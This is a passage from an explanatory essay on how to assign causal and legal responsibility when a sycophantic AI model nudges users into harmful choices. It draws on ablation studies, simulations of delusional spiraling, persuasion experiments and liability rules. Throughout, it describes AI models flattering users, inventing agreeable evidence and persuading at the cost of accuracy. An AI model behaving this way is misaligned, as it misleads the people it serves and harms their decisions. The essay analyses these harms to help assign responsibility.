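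The Shapley value can mislead about what to fix, though. In the right-hand column, whichever change comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets 0.3. But removing one change would eliminate the whole increase in the first case and none of it in the second. An engineer should look at the but-for effects. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a bill, for example if different suppliers had provided the reward and the memory.

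The NESS test counts both changes as causes in both columns. In the middle column, the but-for test gives the same result, because the only set sufficient for the increase contains both changes. In the right-hand column, each change is sufficient by itself, so the NESS test counts both as causes while the but-for test counts neither.

The material-contribution test helps if the company never built the versions with only one change. The company would then know that the rate rose from 2.0% to 2.6%, but not which column correctly explains the rise. A claimant could still try to show that both changes contributed to the flattery, perhaps because the reward favoured praise and memory supplied details to praise. She would need evidence for each change, since one of them may have had no effect.

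### Does emergence defeat attribution?

In the middle column, neither change has any effect alone, but each is a but-for cause of the increase when both are present. So even if no single change produced the flattery, it does not follow that nothing the company did caused it. The causal tests also do not depend on intent, so they can be met even if nobody chose the flattery.

The simplest answer to the company is that someone decided to train the assistant this way, and someone decided to release it. If OpenAI had withheld its April update, ChatGPT users would have kept the earlier version. An investigator can compare the two versions without knowing which training change mattered, as long as the company has kept both.

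But this answer does not tell engineers what went wrong, and it leaves open whether the earlier version would have answered Ana any differently.

Researchers can test a component more directly by ablation, which means removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did something similar by varying the instructions given to an automated judge that scored replies during training. They trained a small model with instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness, and again with instructions that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the first version agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the second. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy; randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows that such instructions can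 cause sycophancy, but it does not show whether they did so in any commercial chatbot.

An ablation can also show that a component's effect depends on which other components are present. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), researchers retrained a small model with different combinations of three rewards. With one reward alone, the sycophancy score rose by 0.24. When they added a second reward, it fell by 0.19. Another combination reduced sycophancy for reasons they could not explain, so even a controlled experiment may establish an effect without explaining it.

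The main drawback is the number of models researchers must train. Testing every combination of two changes takes four models, but ten changes would take 1,024, and researchers may have to repeat each run because training is partly random. Removing the ten changes one at a time takes only 11 models, including the original, but misses changes that can substitute for each other. Comparing published copies from successive stages, as Yang and colleagues did, takes much less computation, but does not show what a later stage would have done without the earlier ones.

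The result of an ablation also depends on how harm is measured. Standard tests missed the behaviour that Williams and Carroll's model showed towards susceptible users, so an ablation scored on those tests could have found no effect. Even a perfect ablation would explain only why the assistant flatters people and wouldn't show whether the flattery changed Ana's choice.

Emergence makes it harder, and sometimes too expensive, to identify which part of the training was responsible. The company's decisions may still have contributed to the result.

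### Loops between a user and a model

Suppose the assistant's replies depend on how confident Ana sounds, and her confidence depends on the replies. If the causal model has only one variable for her confidence and one for the reply, each variable's equation depends on the other variable, and the equations may have several solutions or none. We can avoid this by using separate variables for each turn. Her confidence after turn 1 then influences the reply at turn 2, which influences her confidence after turn 2, and no influence runs backwards in time.

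For example, suppose Ana's confidence in the fund starts at 51 points. Each reply raises it by 5 points if it is above 50 and lowers it by 5 if it is below. She decides after the fourth reply and buys if her confidence is at least 60.

| After reply | What happened | If reply 1 had been a warning | If reply 3 had been a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 46 | 56 |
| 2 | 61 | 41 | 61 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 | 56 |
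| 4 | 71 | 31 | 61 |

A warning at turn 3 would have moved her down 10 points, and she would still have bought. The same warning at turn 1 would have moved her below 50, and the assistant would then have agreed with her doubts instead. The first reply is therefore a but-for cause and the third is not, although they were equally flattering. The assistant's habit of agreeing is also a but-for cause, since neutral replies that did not move her would have left her at 51. Whatever put her at 51 rather than 49 at the start, perhaps a remark by her friend, is another.

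Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such a loop with an idealised user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, the chatbot presents a piece of evidence, and she revises her belief. A sycophantic chatbot picks or invents evidence that supports what she has just said, but has no goal of convincing her of any particular claim. She became 99% certain of something false in half the simulations with a fully sycophantic chatbot, and almost never with an impartial one.

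The researchers also removed the feedback loop by replacing the sycophantic chatbot with one that made up evidence at random, whatever the user had said. This chatbot also led some users into false certainty, but significantly fewer, so the feedback had an effect beyond that of the false evidence. A chatbot that could only select true facts still caused some spirals.

For real people, there is evidence about each half of the loop but less about the whole. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a profile of the user came just before the user's question, so information about a user can make a model more agreeable. On the human side, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with an assigned model for three weeks or use no AI. Users of the sycophantic model felt increasingly understood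 by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. But the model kept no memory between conversations, so it could not adapt to them from one session to the next. In another three-week study, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people with a sycophantic model increasingly used it as an oracle on personal questions, but the trend did not differ significantly from those in the other groups.

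### Several systems acting on one user

Suppose Ana's assistant writes a summary of her plans, a budgeting app reads the summary and marks her as ready to invest, and her bank's AI agent then offers to make the transfer. Each system does something fairly harmless, but together they make a risky purchase very easy. Du and Chen designed their auditing system, Audita, for incidents with several contributors like this. Every participant signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and Audita stores them in a record that exposes tampering. After an incident it works in three steps:

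- It discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome, which deals with preemption.
- It looks for the smallest groups of remaining messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, if necessary holding other messages fixed. The fewer messages this takes, the higher the degree of responsibility.
- It reruns the incident without those messages, and reports them as causes only if the risk of the outcome falls by a margin set in advance.

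The first two steps find the same causes as the NESS test in models where adding a cause never prevents the outcome. The third step lets another party check a claim about what would have happened. Audita also flags participants that just passed on someone else's message. If the budgeting app had only copied the assistant's recommendation, the audit would show where the recommendation came from.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on groups of language models working together on mathematics problems. Its error was about a third of that of the usual method, in which another language model reads the log and names a culprit. On simulated incidents based on public records of robot accidents, Audita recovered the responsibility that the researchers had built in, and forged records did not change its verdict. On real accidents, it did not blame anyone, while the language-model judges always named someone.

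Audita would be harder to apply to Ana's case. Three competing companies would have to keep a shared record, and her friend's advice would not be in it. Audita also treats each message as present or absent, so it compares a flattering reply with no reply rather than with a neutral one. An investigator could adapt the replay by substituting a neutral summary and checking whether the bank's agent would still have offered the transfer. This would not show whether Ana would have accepted it.

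## Population-level influence: small shifts across many users

An AI system has a population-level effect when it causes people to make some choice more often. The effect can span thousands of decisions, and researchers can measure the increase even if they cannot identify any one person who would have chosen differently without the system.

Suppose a million people use Ana's assistant, and 23,000 of them make a harmful choice, such as moving money they cannot afford to lose into a risky fund. In a comparable million without the assistant, 20,000 do. The two groups would be comparable if, for example, researchers had decided at random who got the assistant. Leaving sampling error aside, three figures describe the effect:

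- The excess is 23,000 − 20,000 = 3,000 harmful choices.
- The relative risk is 23,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.15, so the choice is 15% more common with the assistant.
- The attributable share is 3,000 ÷ 23,000, or 13%. This is the proportion of the 23,000 choices that would not have happened without the assistant, provided that it never prevents anyone from making the choice.

Any one user's probability of making a harmful choice rises only from 2.0% to 2.3%. If the second million users had used a neutral assistant instead of none, the excess harmful choices would measure the effect of the flattery rather than of the whole product.

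### How likely is it that the assistant changed one user's choice?

Suppose Ana is one of the 23,000 and we know nothing else about her. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both occurred. For Ana, this is the probability that the assistant passes the but-for test, meaning that she would have left her savings alone without it, given that she used it and moved them.

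The experiment does not determine this probability. Some users would make the harmful choice with or without the assistant, some only with it, and some only without it, perhaps because the assistant would talk them out of it. We know the total who make the harmful choice with the assistant and the total without it, but not the size of each group. Each row of the table fits these totals.

| How often the assistant prevents the choice | Would choose either way | Only with the assistant | Only without it | Probability of necessity |
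|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 13% |
| Sometimes | 10,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 | 57% |
| As often as possible | 0 | 23,000 | 20,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the assistant talks 20,000 people out of a harmful choice and leads 23,000 others into one. The experiment would still show an excess of only 3,000 harmful choices.

If p is the rate with the assistant and q the rate without it, the probability of necessity is at least (p − q)/p, which is 0.003/0.023, or 13%. It is at most the smaller of (1 − q)/p and 1. Here (1 − q)/p is far above 1, so the upper limit is 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that no narrower range follows from the experiment alone.

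To narrow the range to a single value, 13%, we have to assume that the assistant never prevents the choice. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". It is often reasonable for a poison, but less so for an agreeable assistant, which may also agree with users leaning towards caution. So 13% is better treated as a minimum.

The calculation also assumes that we know Ana was exposed. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives a correction for cases where we do not. We multiply the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place, given the outcome. If there is a 50% chance that Ana read the assistant's reply before she moved her money, the 13% falls to 6.5%.

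### Why every claimant can lose

To win compensation under the but-for test, Ana must show a probability above 50% that the assistant caused her choice. If the attributable share is her only evidence, she can show only 13%. Every other user in the group has the same problem, so all 23,000 would lose their cases, even though at least 3,000 of them would not have made the choice without the assistant.

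Some American courts apply this reasoning as a rule that an exposure must more than double the risk. Since p/q is the relative risk, the minimum probability of necessity, (p − q)/p, equals 1 − 1/(relative risk), which is above 50% exactly when the relative risk is above 2. To meet this threshold in our example, more than 40,000 users would have to make the harmful choice. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists decisions that apply the rule, including a 2001 case against Baxter Healthcare in which the court excluded expert testimony about causation and noted that the epidemiological evidence needed a relative risk above 2.

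Under this rule, a company would owe nothing if 39,000 users made the choice, even though that is 19,000 more than expected. But if 42,000 did, all of them could win, including 20,000 who might have made the choice anyway.

English law has no such rule. The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) concerned Enid Costello, who died of mesothelioma after exposure to asbestos at work and in the general environment. Her exposure at work raised her risk by only 18%, close to the 15% in our example. Her estate still won because the court applied the exception from *Fairchild*, under which a material increase in risk is enough. According to the court's press summary, epidemiological evidence alone is not a satisfactory basis for finding causation. A case note, *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd*, reports that Lord Phillips thought the doubling test did not apply where two agents had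 operated together.

This is a sensible limit. In the original savings case, Ana would have made the same choice without the assistant's reply, so she adds nothing to the effect the experiment measures, even though the reply was a NESS cause of her decision. The probability of necessity is the probability that the assistant was a but-for cause, so a figure of 13% does not mean an 87% chance that it played no part.

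### Where the doubling rule misleads

The rule can give the wrong answer even as a way of applying the but-for test. Tian and Pearl call it conservative. If nothing confounds the comparison, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability above 50%, but the probability can also exceed 50% when the relative risk is lower. In the middle row of the table above, the relative risk is only 1.15, yet the assistant probably made the difference.

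People who choose to use a product may also differ from those who take part in a trial. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the usual formula gives a probability of only 12.5% that the drug was necessary for a given death. Outside the trial, two of the 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. Combining the two sets of data shows that the drug caused both deaths among the patients who chose it, even though they died less often than those who avoided it.

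The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 1.4% of them, or 28, would have died. The 28 who died without taking it account for all of those deaths, so the two who took it and died would have survived without it. In this example, terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, which the trial alone could not show.

Tian and Pearl chose these numbers to make the point, and real data will rarely give such a clear answer. But the same method could help with AI if a company combined a randomised test of its assistant with records of what people did when they could choose whether to use it.

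A study can also miss harm when the assistant changes only the timing of a purchase. Suppose the assistant leads 3,000 people to buy in June instead of November, and the fund collapses in August. A study that counts purchases over the whole year finds no excess, although the assistant caused all 3,000 losses. American guides to scientific evidence warn that the doubling rule is unreliable when an exposure merely brings a disease forward. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this, because epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for particular periods after exposure. That is a good answer if someone has collected the dates, which should be feasible for an AI company that logs every conversation.

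An average can also hide a small group of users who are affected much more than the rest. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that data on people's characteristics can narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds. For example, suppose 2% of the million users are especially susceptible to flattery, the same proportion as in one of Williams and Carroll's simulations, and that the assistant never prevents the choice.

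| Users | Harmful choices without the assistant | With it | Excess | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 susceptible | 400 | 2,900 | 2,500 | 86% |
| 980,000 others | 19,600 | 20,100 | 500 | 2.5% |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 23,000 | 3,000 | 13% |

A susceptible user can now prove her case on the balance of probabilities, and another user's case is weaker than it first appeared. The average of 13% describes neither of them well. Ana would therefore want to know whether the company had tested its assistant on people like her. Researchers should define the groups before anyone sees the data, because otherwise each side's lawyers would look for a group that suited their case.

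### One provider and many providers

The company in the original example is a but-for cause of the excess, even though no affected user can be identified. Without its assistant, the total would be 20,000 instead of 23,000. We can be as sure of this as we are of the experiment, and we need no assumption about prevention because the claim is about the total, not any particular person. The but-for test therefore works well for a population even where it fails for each member.

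This changes when several companies offer similar products. Suppose ten companies each serve 100,000 of the million users, all ten assistants flatter equally, and a neutral assistant would have no effect on the number of harmful choices.

| What changes | Total harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23,000 |
| One company stops flattering and keeps its users | 22,700 |
| One company stops flattering and its users move to rivals that flatter | 23,000 |
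| All ten companies stop flattering | 20,000 |

If users stay, each company is a but-for cause of 300 choices. If they leave for a rival, the total depends on all ten companies together but not on any one of them. The neutral-reply baseline does not solve this problem, because it shows what a company's replies contributed to the choices of users who stayed, while the total depends on where users would have gone.

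Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, argues that such substitution is common in markets. A clothing manufacturer that treats its workers better may lose orders to a harsher rival, so the workers as a whole are no better off. In his simplest example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist named George can take a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, another scientist will do the same work, so his taking the job doesn't change how many weapons there are.

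Under the NESS test, George is still a cause of the weapons he develops, just as a company is still a cause when its users would otherwise have moved to a rival's flattering model. It is unclear whether users would move, because experiments have given mixed evidence about how much people prefer agreeable models.

When companies all influence the same people, removing any one company can also leave the total effect unchanged. If a million users each consult three assistants that make the same endorsement, and any one endorsement is enough to persuade them, removing one assistant doesn't change the total. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem in the Covid-19 insurance case, where no single infection was necessary for the national restrictions.

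### The harmless torturers

Philosophers have studied such cases mainly to find out whether it can be wrong to do something that makes no difference. The best-known example is Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, which Nefsky retells in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A victim is attached to a machine that gives electric shocks, and a thousand torturers each turn its dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference any single notch makes, but together they leave him in agony. Each torturer can say that the pain would have been just as bad if he had done nothing.

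Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Nefsky objects that this does not explain who belongs to the set. If a torturer turned the dial by one notch and this made no difference to the pain, he can deny that he was part of the group that caused it. Under the NESS test, an act belongs to the set if it was a necessary part of some group of acts that was sufficient for the harm. This answers the causal part of Nefsky's objection, but she also asks why membership should give anyone a reason to act differently, which a causal test cannot explain.

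Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, instead denies that everyone's act could be harmless. He first considers acts that can trigger a large effect. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. If shoppers buy exactly 50 in a day, each purchase makes a difference, because he would have ordered one crate fewer if any one shopper had not bought a chicken. If they buy 67, no single purchase makes a difference. A shopper who does not know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference of 25 chickens. Her expected effect is therefore one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for each chicken sold.

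Suppose 1,000 AI apps each raise the confidence of all our million users by one point. Three users need one extra point to make the harmful choice, another three need two, and so on up to 1,000. Together the apps cause 3,000 harmful choices, but removing any one app would prevent only the three that needed all 1,000 points.

Each app is thus a but-for cause of three choices, but these are the same three choices for every app. Multiplying three by 1,000 apps gives the whole excess of 3,000 only by counting those choices 1,000 times. The other 2,997 choices did not depend on any single app. By the NESS test, every app was a cause of all 3,000 choices, since for a user who needed 500 points, any 500 of the apps form a sufficient set.

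The expected effect matches the average here because we spread the users evenly. If all 3,000 had needed 100 points or fewer, removing any one app would have changed nothing, even though the average would still be three choices per app. Budolfson (2018) makes this sort of objection to Kagan in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, arguing that the expected effect of one act need not equal the average effect of all such acts. So we cannot infer from a company's market share what would happen if it alone changed its product, and someone has to investigate that separately.

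The torturers are a harder case for Kagan because pain does not seem to have a trigger, but he argues that it must have one. If we asked the victim at each setting whether he was in pain, he would answer "no" at the start and "yes" at the end. His answer has to change somewhere, so at least one notch must make a difference he can feel.

Nefsky replies that the boundary may be vague. Kagan's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does. As Venkatesh summarises her view, everyone has to confront this paradox, and Kagan cannot simply use it to prove that a sharp boundary exists. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Nefsky exposes serious flaws in Kagan's argument, but not that its conclusion is false. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of vagueness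 all imply a threshold.

For most of the harms discussed so far, we do not need to settle this dispute. Ana either moves her savings or does not, so some amount of influence is enough to change her decision, even if nobody can identify that amount. Vagueness matters more when the harm is a matter of degree, such as growing hostility between political parties or a general loss of caution about money. In those cases, a company may be able to say truthfully that nobody would have noticed the difference if its product had been neutral.

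Even then, the product could have contributed something. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a change without making the difference between one outcome and another. She is writing about what people have reason to do, but the idea also supports the material-contribution test.

### What experiments have measured

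The figures in our example are invented. Researchers have measured average effects in real populations, but mostly effects on attitudes. In several of the largest studies, they told the AI to persuade.

The study closest to unintended influence is a field experiment on the social network X. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 Americans install a browser extension that reordered their own feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed participants either more or fewer of them. Those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Reordering the posts was enough to change participants' feelings,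 without any system trying to persuade them.

The comparison was with the participants' ordinary feeds, so the result shows what X could change by ranking these posts differently. It does not measure the effect of X as a whole or show that its ranking manipulates people. We also can't tell from an average shift of two points how many people changed, because the average would be the same if everyone moved by two points or if a tenth of them moved by 20 and the rest did not move.

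Writing assistants can influence people through the words they suggest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had help from a model set up to favour one side. People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards that side. The assistant did this only by suggesting text. The researchers chose the slant deliberately, but one that came from training by accident could presumably work in the same way.

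The largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested deliberate influence. In three experiments, 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The average conversation moved people's views by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Further training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and different instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now outdo even skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

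These results show how much a model can influence people when someone wants it to. They are not estimates of how much Ana's assistant influences people when nobody has given it that goal. They are still relevant to unintended influence because training on users' approval might accidentally strengthen some of the same techniques.

None of these studies could have detected the effect in our example. To have an 80% chance of finding a rise from 2.0% to 2.3% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 37,000 people in each group. They would also have to record what people did with their money rather than what they said about it. Outside researchers can rarely run such a study, but a company with millions of users can compare two versions of its product on that scale in an ordinary week. The company responsible may therefore be the only one able to detect a shift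 large enough to harm thousands of people.

### Paying for harm that nobody can trace

Suppose each of the 23,000 users loses £6,000, as Ana did in an earlier example. The assistant added 3,000 of these losses, which total £18 million. How much the company pays depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Each user receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full damages if the assistant probably made the difference | Nothing | Nothing |
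| Full damages if the assistant contributed materially | £6,000, if she can prove it | Up to £138 million |
| Damages in proportion to the probability | About £783 | £18 million |
| A public claim | Nothing directly | A penalty or the cost of a programme |

Proportional damages give every user 13% of her loss. The company pays for exactly the harm it added, so it has the right incentive to fix its product. But the 3,000 people whose choices the product changed receive far too little, and the other 20,000 are paid for losses they would have suffered anyway. Better evidence reduces this problem. Using the figures for susceptible users, a court would award each susceptible user about £5,172 and everyone else about £149, for the same total of £18 million.

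If the assistant also prevents harmful choices, £18 million is only the net loss. In the middle row of the first table, the assistant led 13,000 people into a harmful choice and saved 10,000 from one, a net increase of 3,000. Tort law does not usually let a defendant offset harm to some people with benefits to others, so proportional damages based on the net increase would be too low.

Courts have been cautious about this solution. In 2006 the House of Lords decided that employers who had merely increased the risk of mesothelioma should pay only in proportion to the risk they had added. Parliament reversed the decision for that disease within months, so that victims could again recover full damages from any one responsible employer.

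Market-share liability deals with a different kind of uncertainty. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. Many companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which one had made the pills her mother took. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

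The court assumed at that stage that DES had harmed the plaintiff. Ana is in the opposite position, because her chat history shows which assistant she used but not whether it changed her mind. Market shares can't be used to determine whether it did. They would be more useful if she knew that a flattering assistant had changed her mind but she had lost the records showing which one.

They could also help to divide a bill among many companies once someone has shown the companies' combined effect. In the 1,000-app example, an equal division would charge each app £18,000 and cover the whole £18 million. Kagan rejects using such shares to judge what one person's act achieves. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, crediting each with five lives could wrongly justify the fifth person's decision to stay when she could have saved someone else. This is a good objection to using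 shares to decide what to do, but it doesn't apply when they are used afterwards to decide who pays.

A claim brought on behalf of the public does not require identifying individual victims. New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children and teenagers. A jury found that Meta had hidden the extent of the mental health harm its apps caused and returned a $375 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In a later phase, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole. On 6 August 2026, the judge ruled that Meta had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big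 Tech review* (2026) reports a total of $942 million.

A New Mexico judge compared Meta's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The comparison suits population-level influence because a town can show that a factory's smoke has made its people less healthy without proving which residents' coughs the smoke caused.

*New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026) describes the money as funding for an abatement programme, which is meant to reduce the harm. The programme's cost doesn't measure how much of the crisis Meta caused, because other platforms may have contributed, and a programme that treats every affected teenager will also treat some whom Meta never harmed. A state that brought similar claims against several companies would still need a way to divide the cost between them.

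In the case of Ana's assistant, the state could base a public claim on the excess of 3,000 choices without having to find the 3,000 people. It could also ask the court to order the company to change the assistant, which would protect future users. The EU's ban on manipulative AI likewise covers harm to groups. But a programme of free financial advice would not return Ana's savings. To recover them, she would still need evidence about her own decision.
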